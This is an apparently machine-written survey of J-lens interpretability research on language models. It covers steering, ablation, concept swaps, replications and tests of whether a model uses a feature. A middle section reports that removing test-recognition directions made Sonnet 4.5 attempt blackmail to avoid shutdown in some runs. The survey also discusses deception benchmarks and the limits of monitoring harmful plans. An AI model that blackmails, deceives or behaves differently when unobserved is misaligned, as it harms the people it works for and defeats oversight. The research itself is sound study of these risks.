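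The sparse inventory that gradient pursuit produces suits questions about how many concepts are present, because variants of one word don't fill the list.

Researchers can use the same methods to read a direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* derives a direction for the assistant persona in each of 31 languages by subtracting Qwen3-32B's average activation during role-play from its average during ordinary replies. For 26 of the 31 languages, pursuit selected "recommendations" or "policies" first. Ranking tokens by inner product also showed those at the opposite end of the direction, which were mostly Chinese literary terms.

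The J-lens can also correct the label of an SAE feature. One feature looked like a feature for technical writing because it fired most strongly on scientific prose, such as a passage about neutron capture, but the top J-lens tokens for its decoder direction included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the label these tokens suggested by steering against the feature while the model worked through a contrived scenario. Steering reduced the number of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test from 28 to 10 out of 50.

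### Steering and ablating one concept

The simplest edit is to steer along one J-lens vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues steered along the "lightning" vector to test whether Sonnet 4.5 notices a thought injected into the user's message. The model named lightning only when its reply reached the point of identifying the thought, so the vector made the word available without forcing the model to say it at once.

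The right strength depends on the length of the activation, which varies between layers. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, therefore used

h ← h + α · (‖h‖/‖v_q‖) · v_q.

With α = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the activation. They steered the last ten layers of three open models at the final token of the prompt, using the token that most often ranked first in the J-lens readout at that position. They then raised the strength in steps of 0.01, in both directions, until the answer's meaning changed. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers changed at an average strength of 0.127 and its wrong answers at 0.043. So a strength that barely affects one answer can be far more than is required to change another. The required strength was only moderately useful for detecting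 wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75 across models and datasets.

Nanda argues that errors in the lens probably matter more for interventions, such as ablation, than for reading. Suppose a model stores a concept along (1, 0) with strength 5, but the J-lens vector is (0.8, 0.6). The score is 4, which is high enough to notice. Ablation gives

(5, 0) − 4·(0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, −2.4).

This leaves 36% of the concept and adds −2.4 along a direction where the activation was zero. Subtracting 6.25 times the vector would remove the whole concept but add −3.75 along that direction.

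The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used 63 descriptions that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. They asked the model either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept's vector late in the network, from 75% to 92% of its depth, made the model less likely to name the concept in both cases. Ablating it from 38% to 54% had almost no effect when the model was asked to name the concept, but when asked for something else, the model named the concept about five times as often. An equally large change to the vector of another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to use the concept's vector in the earlier layers to avoid naming the concept.

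### The lens-coordinate swap

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation. Let v_s be the J-lens vector of the source token, which the researcher wants to replace, and v_t the vector of the target token. With these as the columns of a matrix V, the researcher computes

c = V⁺h, where V⁺ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

and then applies

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c).

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries of c are the coefficients of the linear combination of v_s and v_t closest to h, and σ swaps them.

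For example, let "spider" have the vector v_s = (1, 0, 0) and "ant" the vector v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the activation be h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). Then

h = 3·v_s + 1·v_t + (0, 0, 5),

so the coordinates are (3, 1). Exchanging them gives (1, 3), and the activation becomes

1·v_s + 3·v_t + (0, 0, 5) = (2.8, 2.4, 5).

The third entry stays at 5 because it lies outside the plane of the two vectors.

The coordinate of "ant" is 1, but its inner product with the activation, v_t·h, is 2.8. The other 1.8 comes from "spider", because the two vectors overlap. Exchanging the inner products, 3.6 and 2.8, would change each coordinate by only 0.8, to (2.2, 1.8), and "spider" would still have the larger coordinate.

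Researchers can also multiply the change by a factor α. With α = 2, the coordinates in the example become (−1, 5). The negative "spider" coordinate may be outside the natural range.

In most of their experiments, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swap coordinates at every token position and across a band of layers. Repeating the exchange at the next layer could undo it, turning (1, 3) back into (3, 1). They describe their swaps as clamped, which presumably means that they hold the coordinates at the exchanged values. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a post about swaps on open models, reports that smaller models are easy to oversteer and need swaps in fewer layers.

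Removing the source concept and adding the target both contribute to a swap's effect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tests the two steps separately on five models, using vectors built from the J-lens for multi-token concepts. By its stricter success measure, full swaps worked in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model. Adding the target alone worked in 7% to 55%, and removing the source alone worked in 1% to 2%.

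### Changing an unspoken step

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the J-space changed the answer to "Rugby". This is a weak test of reasoning, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make particular words more likely. Swapping a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer is more informative.

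The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changes the completion to "6".

Swaps can also change what the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended the second line with "the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the model wrote that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model must have used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

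In a third example, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words for the appropriate strategy, and swapping them flipped the choice in both directions. Nanda sees no good alternative explanation for this result.

To measure how often swaps work, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used 50 factual prompts with one unspoken step. For each prompt, they swapped the true intermediate concept for a random one from the same category, and counted the swap as successful if the answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

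Similar swaps work when the intermediate concept comes from an image. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, a model saw a Canadian flag and was asked which region contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". Replacing the J-space content related to the country changed the answer to "Athens, Attica". Across 40 questions about flags, replacing only the country content could redirect the answer, and replacing the capital content too gave better control.

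A swap might also succeed by inserting the answer directly. If the vector for "ant" points partly towards "6", the swap could add "6" without the model using "ant" to work it out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, as one would expect if the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

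Nanda considers the related possibility that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things, which the model combines with a separate direction for capital cities. If so, swapping either word should be about equally effective at the same layers. The results on Sonnet 4.5 count against this, but in Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts. So the reply to the objection is convincing for Sonnet 4.5 on average, but may not hold for every model and question.

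Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing the vectors for 42 with those for 63 changed the top prediction to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing the vectors for 21 with those for 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Both swaps insert the vectors for 63 but lead to different predictions, so a single answer hidden in those vectors could not explain both results.

### One vector for several questions

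If later computations share one representation of a country, swapping it for another country's should change the answers to different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes such a swap, from "France" to "China", in four prompts. The model gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. If the model had a separate copy of the country for each question, and the swap affected only one copy, at most one answer would have changed.

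Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran a larger test with four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four questions, which gives 12 ordered pairs of items per question and 192 swaps in all. The target's answer became the top prediction in 76 swaps, and in 101 when the swaps were done at double strength.

Most of the successes came from countries, where 42 of 48 swaps worked at normal strength. None of the 48 number swaps worked, and 34 of the 96 month and animal swaps did. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the target's answer often appeared further down the ranking. This is consistent with a change in the right direction that was too small.

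Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that swaps failed mainly when the source concept was only weakly present. They measured its presence as the cosine similarity between the unmodified activation and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarities and number words the lowest.

Part of this relationship follows from the formula, because a swap changes each coordinate by the difference between the two. If the coordinates are (0.3, 0.1), each changes by 0.2, compared with 2 in the "spider" and "ant" example. A failed swap of a weakly present concept is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

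To explain the result for number words, the researchers suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors of the number tokens. In the arithmetic example, swapping the computed values 21 and 42 worked, but swapping 4 or 17, which were already in the prompt, had almost no effect. The model may therefore represent computed numbers differently from those it has just read. Being in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the country names were also in the prompt and swapping them did have an effect.

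### Removing the recognition of a test

Ablating a group of J-lens vectors can test whether a model behaves well partly because it suspects it is being evaluated. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day, so the model could blackmail the executive. Before the model replied, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

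The researchers collected 28 tokens that clearly indicated an artificial situation, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They ablated the J-lens vectors of these tokens in the middle layers at every position, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. With these vectors ablated, the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

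The fall in stated awareness is weak evidence by itself. The ablated vectors promote the words a model would use to call something a test, so without them the model could still recognize the test but not say so. The rise in blackmail is more informative, because the ablation didn't target any words for blackmail. In the example transcripts, the model also treated the shutdown as a real threat after the ablation.

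However, the researchers compared the ablation only with unmodified runs. Without a control that removes 28 unrelated vectors, we can't tell how much of the increase came from general disruption. The model still declined to blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs, mostly for ethical reasons, so suspicion of a test explains at most part of its good behaviour.

### Removing concepts that training implanted

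A second experiment has a better control. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it could put into words, training it on what to say when asked to reflect might also change how it behaves when it isn't asked. They truncated 10,000 transcripts of Haiku 4.5 working on tasks and added to each a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude in its context. The researchers then trained it to give the same answers without the principles. They call this counterfactual reflection training.

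They tested the model on two benchmarks, neither of which asks it to reflect. In one, the model has to summarise the progress of an agent that failed to find a software bug and inserted a fake one. In the other, the model plays a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by overstating legal risks. Scores range from 0, if the model admits the fabrication or reveals the instructions, to 1, if it is fully deceptive.

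After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens readouts. The researchers ablated the vectors of 176 such tokens on the first benchmark and 63 on the second, in both the original and the trained model.

| Benchmark | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
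| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, the ablation had no effect on the original model but removed most of the improvement from training. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on the implanted concepts. On the second benchmark, the ablation made both models more deceptive, so only part of the trained model's increase was specific to training. The difference between the two models shrank from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit remained. The remaining benefit may depend on concepts missing from the researchers' list, or on changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

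Neither ablation shows whether reading the J-space would reliably catch harmful plans. In both, the researchers knew what kind of concept they were looking for and removed words that had already appeared in the readouts. Someone monitoring a model would have to notice a plan that nobody had identified, and the plan might have no single-token name.

The model may also carry out a practised behaviour without using the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. The model named the wrong language when asked questions about the passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The researchers warn that enough training could make a harmful behaviour equally automatic.

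## Testing whether the sparse part carries the causal effect

The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output, so changing an activation along them should change the output. Successful swaps therefore don't show that the J-space is special. A model's representation of France has many other components, and replacing those with China's might change the answer just as well. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built representations of concepts without the lens, split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and compared the effects of the two parts.

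### Splitting a concept in two

The first test concerns verbal report. The model silently picks an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then names it. The researchers try to make it name a different item, one that was not among its ten most likely answers. They proceed as follows:

1. Give Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, record the activation just before the reply, and subtract the average for 100 other concepts. The result is the concept vector u.
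2. Use gradient pursuit to find the nonnegative combination of 16 J-lens vectors closest to u. This is the J-space part, u_J. The remainder is u_R = u − u_J.
3. Rescale the edits to the same length, so that neither part has an advantage because of its size.
4. Swap one concept's J-space part for another's and run the remaining layers. Do the same with the remainders.
5. Repeat the swap of the remainders while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, at every layer and position, to their values in the unmodified run.

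The last step is necessary because a change outside the J-space can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. Suppose j is a coordinate inside the J-space and n is one outside it. The next layer computes j′ = j + 0.3n, and the output is 10j′ + n. Raising n by 1 raises the output by 4, of which 3 comes through j′. With j′ clamped, the output rises by only 1, which is the effect of n that bypasses the J-space.

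The second test uses questions that require one unstated step, such as identifying a country that the prompt only hints at. To build a vector for each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediate concepts. They split each vector using 25 J-lens vectors.

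| What the researchers swapped | Verbal report: new item in the top five (%) | Unspoken step: new answer ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0 | 6 |

The J-space part holds a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the first test, and typically 10% to 15% in the second. Yet it has a far larger effect than the remainder in both tests, and most of the remainder's effect disappears under the clamp.

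Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also injected each part into the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed a thought. At its best strength, the J-space part led the model to name the concept almost as often as the pure J-lens vector did. The remainder rarely led the model to name it, even at strengths several times larger, and almost never did under the clamp.

### How much follows from the definition

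Part of the result for verbal report is built into the split. Once pursuit has fitted its coefficients, the remainder is at right angles to every selected vector with a positive coefficient, because otherwise adjusting that coefficient would bring the combination closer to u. If the selected vectors include v_q, the one for the concept's own name, then

v_q·u_R = 0.

This inner product is also the lens's first-order estimate, averaged over contexts, of how much u_R raises the logit of q. The split therefore puts into u_J whatever promotes the concept's name by the lens's estimate, and the experiment then tests whether the model gives that name. This favors u_J from the start. The low success rate of the remainder u_R is still informative, because u_R could have worked through nonlinear effects or effects specific to this kind of prompt.

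The test with an unspoken step is less circular. Replacing France with China succeeds only if the model gives China's capital, or whatever else the prompt asks for, rather than the word "China". The vectors average over different questions, so no single answer should dominate them. This test is therefore better evidence that later computations use the J-space part. The remainder also matters more here, at 28% compared with 5% for verbal report.

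Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions selected by averaging Jacobians can hold any share of the variance, which makes the small share less surprising. *J-Space* adds that a share of variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information.

Because the first test matches the sizes of the edits, it compares the effect of each part per unit of length. A J-space part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector, while the remainder is 97% as long. Giving them equal lengths makes the J-space part almost four times larger relative to the remainder than it is in the concept vector. At natural size, the J-space part's share of the effect could therefore be smaller than in the test. The injection results partly address this concern, since making the remainder several times larger did not make it effective.

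The remainder might also contain a causal direction diluted by irrelevant ones. If 5% of the remainder's squared length lay along a direction that affects later layers and the rest had no effect, an edit of length 1 would move the activation by only 0.22 along that direction. The swap would probably fail even though a direction outside the J-space was causal. Researchers could find such a direction by running distributed alignment search inside the remainder, but they would also need to check for the subspace-patching illusion.

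Finally, these swaps create activations that ordinary text would rarely produce. After a swap of the remainders, the activation can represent France inside the J-space and China outside it. The clamp may strengthen this conflict, because it holds coordinates at their original values instead of at zero. If those coordinates include ones for France, the clamp keeps France in place at every layer. In that case, the fall from 28% to 6% means that the model mostly follows the J-space when the two parts disagree. It does not show whether the remainder would be enough if the J-space contained no country. One way to test that would be to clamp the coordinates to their average values.

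### Present but unused

A concept can appear in the J-space without affecting what the model does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues showed this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task and, at the question's tokens, swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language.

For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

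| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The correct answer to the last question was yes, because the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The swap also changed other inferences, from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks, so reading the J-space alone gave no reason to expect the swap to affect only two of them.

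One weakness is that the researchers edited only the question, so attention could still retrieve plenty of evidence of Spanish from the passage. The model may have continued in Spanish partly because of this evidence, as well as because it uses a separate mechanism. But the same evidence was available when the model named the language, and its answer still followed the edited J-space.

In a second experiment, the researchers edited every position. Models that continue text with fixed-width lines need to track how many characters are in a line. For 11 passages, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue the text, to state the length of a line, or to give the first letter of that length written as a word. They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

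In one passage, the swap changed the model's answer for the length from 46 to 65, and its answer for the first letter of that number word from F to S. It did not move the line breaks in the continued text. Number words were absent from the top readouts when the model was only continuing the text. They appeared at 20 positions when it had to state the length, and at more positions when it had to give the first letter.

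The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because swapping two barely present concepts changes almost nothing. The model broke lines in about the right place with no readable count in the J-space, which is more informative. It must have represented the length in some other way, or too weakly to reach the top readouts.

The question can also determine whether a concept enters the J-space. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model produced "unacceptable", but the lens did not show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three positions in the same text. The model's output was consistent with the grammar in both cases, so it must have represented the property each time.

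### Removing the most active vectors

To study a wider range of tasks, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed most of the active J-space at once. At each position in a chosen band of layers, they found the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors and set the activation's components along them to zero. They did not ablate the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, because doing so might just prevent the model from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy ablations covered different ranges of layers.

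Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken step. On ordinary text, the ablations changed next-token predictions much less at most positions. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently but chose a more generic continuation.

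The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks, using the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation as a reference.

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Score well below Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia (TriviaQA), questions with an unspoken step, translation, sonnets |
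| Smaller loss when the model writes out its reasoning | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), with and without written steps |

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't. But the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In the top row, the model mostly has to choose a label or copy words from a passage, while in the middle row it has to produce words that may not be in the prompt. Removing directions that promote words could hurt performance on the middle-row tasks even if they required no reasoning. Sparing the likely next tokens protects the word the model is about to write, but not words it is preparing for later.

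The mathematics problems help to separate these explanations. Writing out the steps takes many more words, so if the ablation mainly damaged word production, it should do more harm when the model writes them out. It did less, which fits the view that written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise hold in the J-space. Trivia fits the proposed division less well. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, yet the ablation badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, which consists largely of factual questions. They suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then they could no longer use the battery to test whether automatic tasks are independent of it.

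The researchers compared the medium ablation with removing random directions. Ten random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions hold only about 0.2% of an activation's squared length on average, so removing them takes away much less than removing the ten most active J-lens vectors, unless the researchers enlarge the control. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the activation from outside the J-space. The ablation also isn't perfectly selective. As *J-Space* notes, ablating more vectors or later layers tends to make the model's writing less coherent.

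In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid ran a similar ablation on Qwen3.6-27B and the looped models Ouro and Huginn, using prompts the models had answered correctly.

| What they removed | Answers still correct: Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Ouro (%) | Huginn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of the concept in the question | 72 | 71 | 61 |
| Vector of the answer | 53 | 19 | 0 |
| Ten vectors selected by pursuit | 64 | 0 | 4 |
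| Vector of an unrelated word | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten vectors of random words | 97 | 88 | 93 |

These controls use J-lens vectors, so they rule out the possibility that removing any such vector does damage. But they remove less of the activation, because a random word's vector is usually inactive. Removing ten vectors left most of Qwen's answers intact, whereas heavy ablation left Sonnet 4.5 with almost none on questions with an unspoken step. The prompts differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. If the ten vectors included the answer's own, some of Qwen's loss would reflect difficulty saying the answer.

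Removing too little can give a misleading result, as in Wang and Reid's test of Ouro, a model that runs its layers four times. When they removed the concept's vector during the second pass only, Ouro still gave all 42 answers. When they removed ten vectors during the same pass, it still gave only 6 of the 42. The later passes could apparently rebuild one missing vector but not ten.

Ablation can also reveal a causal role that is hard to detect by decoding. *A Bag of Concepts?* found that the J-space was no better than a random subspace for decoding which entity fills which role in a sentence. Yet removing ten J-lens vectors at the entity's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT made the model worse at matching entities to roles. The deficit was 0.28 with the standard lens, 0.33 with another version of it and 0.30 with the R-lens, and nearly all of it was specific to matching entities to roles. The effect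 therefore doesn't depend on the details of one lens, though all three lenses come from the same family of methods.

### What the lens puts on the wrong side

The split divides an activation according to what the J-lens can express, which may differ from what the model uses. The lens has no vector for a concept that needs several tokens, so most of that concept's representation ends up in the remainder. The same happens if a concept's J-lens vector points slightly away from the direction the model uses. Both errors make the share of variance outside the J-space look larger and could account for some of the remainder's 28% success rate on questions with an unspoken step. However, if the misplaced directions were very influential, swapping the remainder should have worked more often under the clamp.

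A similar problem can arise in early layers. The clamp controls only the coordinates the lens defines, so if these layers represent concepts that the lens can't read, the clamp will miss them too.

Wang and Reid argue that the lens has a more basic limitation. They reason that because it measures influence on the output, it must miss anything the model is holding but not currently using. When they asked their three models to bring an unmentioned concept to mind, the lens ranked that concept no higher than comparable words.

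This overstates the problem, because the lens is an average over other prompts. If a model stores an idle concept along the same direction it uses when the concept is active, the lens will still find it. For example, "Spanish" was readable while Sonnet 4.5 continued the passage, even though swapping it had no effect. The lens would miss an idle concept stored in a different form, and the failed experiment can't distinguish that case from one where the model never represented the concept.

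### Outside reviews and replications

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). One reply is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in some shared set of directions, and that the J-lens gives useful but approximate access to them. Nanda thinks the strongest evidence is that researchers can redirect a model's answer by changing an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Nanda is less sure about the paper's more detailed claims, such as those about the J-space's structure, and expects some of them not to hold in other models.

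In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say they think the language experiment closely matches their theory of how the brain shares information between specialised processes. They wanted more evidence that concepts compete for limited space, and proposed asking a model to hold two concepts at once. Anthropic then added an experiment in which the model had to hold a concept while doing arithmetic. Its performance fell moderately, which is some evidence of a limit but doesn't establish how closely this limit resembles the human one.

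Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had mixed results:

- Swaps changed the item the model named, but the effect was weak.
- Tests in which the intermediate concept was in a different language from the output worked, for both reading and intervention.
- On factual questions with an unspoken step, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more.
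- The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed.

The result on factual questions matters most here because it again raises the objection that swapping an intermediate works only by inserting part of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from errors in the replication or from a weaker model.

Wang and Reid had more success with Qwen. The table compares their swaps and injections with those on Claude models.

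| Test | Claude (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Ouro (%) | Huginn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New item reaches the top five in verbal report | 88 | 69 | 80 | 98 |
| Swapping an unspoken step gives the new answer | 54–70 | 52 | 29 | 6 |
| Swapping one concept across several questions gives the new answers | 40 | 42 | 38 | 13 |
| Model names an injected concept | Over 50 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

Some of the low scores reflect the models' limited ability to answer the questions. Without any intervention, Qwen correctly answered 63% of the questions with an unspoken step, Ouro 48% and Huginn 28%. Qwen's 52% is therefore quite high, but Wang and Reid did not compare it with swapping the answer, so the result doesn't settle the issue raised by Nanda's replication.

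Doubling the strength of the swap across several questions raised the success rate from 40% to 53% in Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 38% to 7% in Ouro and from 13% to 1% in Huginn. This fits Neuronpedia's observation that smaller models are easy to oversteer. A swap may therefore fail because the edit pushed the activation too far from its natural range.

Wang and Reid also tested whether a concept is more readable when the task requires it. In Qwen, the name of a passage's language was always readable when it was relevant and never when it was incidental. In Sonnet 4.5, it was equally readable in all four tasks. Even when the researchers asked directly for the number of characters in a line, it was readable in 9% of cases in Qwen, compared with 100% in Ouro. The vocabulary may be partly responsible. Many models split numbers into separate digits, as Nanda notes, so a lens for single tokens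 has no vector for 46 in those models. Wang and Reid only read the J-space in these tests and didn't swap its contents, so the results don't replicate the finding that the same swap changes some tasks and not others.

Qwen's vocabulary may also let the lens detect concepts that it would miss with an English-centred one. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", in the readouts for ambiguous text such as puns and the opening lines of poems. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise wordplay or continue a rhyme. But ablating them had little effect, and steering at a single position didn't work. They consider the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that steering can simply disrupt a model.

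On much older and smaller models, even the readout can fail. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens, which skips the Jacobian. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the average ranks at the remaining layer were almost identical (220 and 221). Changing the amount of data and several other settings did not help. These results are not evidence against the causal results on larger models.

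*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* repeated the injected-thoughts experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, splitting the injected vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The model named the concept in 80% of trials with the J-space part and in none with the remainder. The remainder held 70% of the vector's squared length, leaving the J-space part a much larger share than the 6% to 7% it held in Sonnet 4.5. A natural-language autoencoder could still identify the concept from the remainder.

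Injecting the remainder also raised the log-probability of the concept's token by as much as 21.1, which multiplies its probability by more than a billion. The model may still not say the token, because its initial probability can be extremely low. The remainder therefore affects Llama's output probabilities, but a test that counts only the concepts the model names would miss this effect.

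## Steering a feature and showing that the model uses it

A strong enough edit can change a model's output through computations that the model never performs on ordinary text. So a successful injection or steering experiment shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that it normally uses that direction. A stricter test sets the feature only to values it takes on real inputs, and measures how much of the natural difference in behaviour between those inputs this reproduces.

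### Hidden pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active under an intervention and affects behaviour. The toy model's extra term, 10·max(0, x₂ − 4), is an example.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions depend on such a pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted some in four pretrained models. Each planted unit computes

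a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP and b lies just above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The units are silent on all these prompts, so the model's answers stay the same. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen switch the units off. If the answer flips back, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

On a task about gendered pronouns, checking how close the edited activation was to natural ones did not reliably catch these cases. The distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, because successes that depended on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than other successes were.

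Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen clamped each later neuron to the range it covers in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When they spread the pathway over 128 neurons that each stayed in range, so that only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

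In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being out of range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity when Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search at the final token but barred it from the main directions of variation and from the direction it would normally find. The problem therefore seems rare in the smaller models, although this check would miss pathways whose neurons all stay in range.

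### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims:

- **Association:** the feature's value tracks the concept on held-out inputs.
- **Control:** editing the feature changes the behaviour as predicted. The researcher should report the value the edit reaches and compare it with the natural range.
- **Sufficiency:** copying the feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that doesn't is enough to reproduce the behaviour.
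- **Use:** the model's own computation depends on the feature's natural value.

Steering tests whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, whereas probing tests only whether the two are associated. To test whether a feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour and whether the model uses it, Che and Li pair a target input c₁, where they expect more of the behaviour, with a comparison input c₀. In their main case, the behaviour is abstention, which includes admitting ignorance, declining to answer and rejecting the question's premise. Here c₁ is a question about an entity unfamiliar to the model, and c₀ is a question about a familiar one.

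Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c with the feature set to z. The natural contrast is

Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input:

ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ.

Removal copies the comparison's value into the target input:

ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ.

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. The researcher then restores the feature to Z₁ and leaves the earlier edit in place. If Y_U is the behaviour after the earlier edit and Y_UR the behaviour after restoration,

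ρ_rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U].

Che and Li call ρ_install the sufficiency strength, and the larger of ρ_remove and ρ_rescue the use strength.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature is a direction at layer 15, calculated as the difference between the mean activations for unknown and known entities. The experiment uses 400 pairs of questions.

| Run | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
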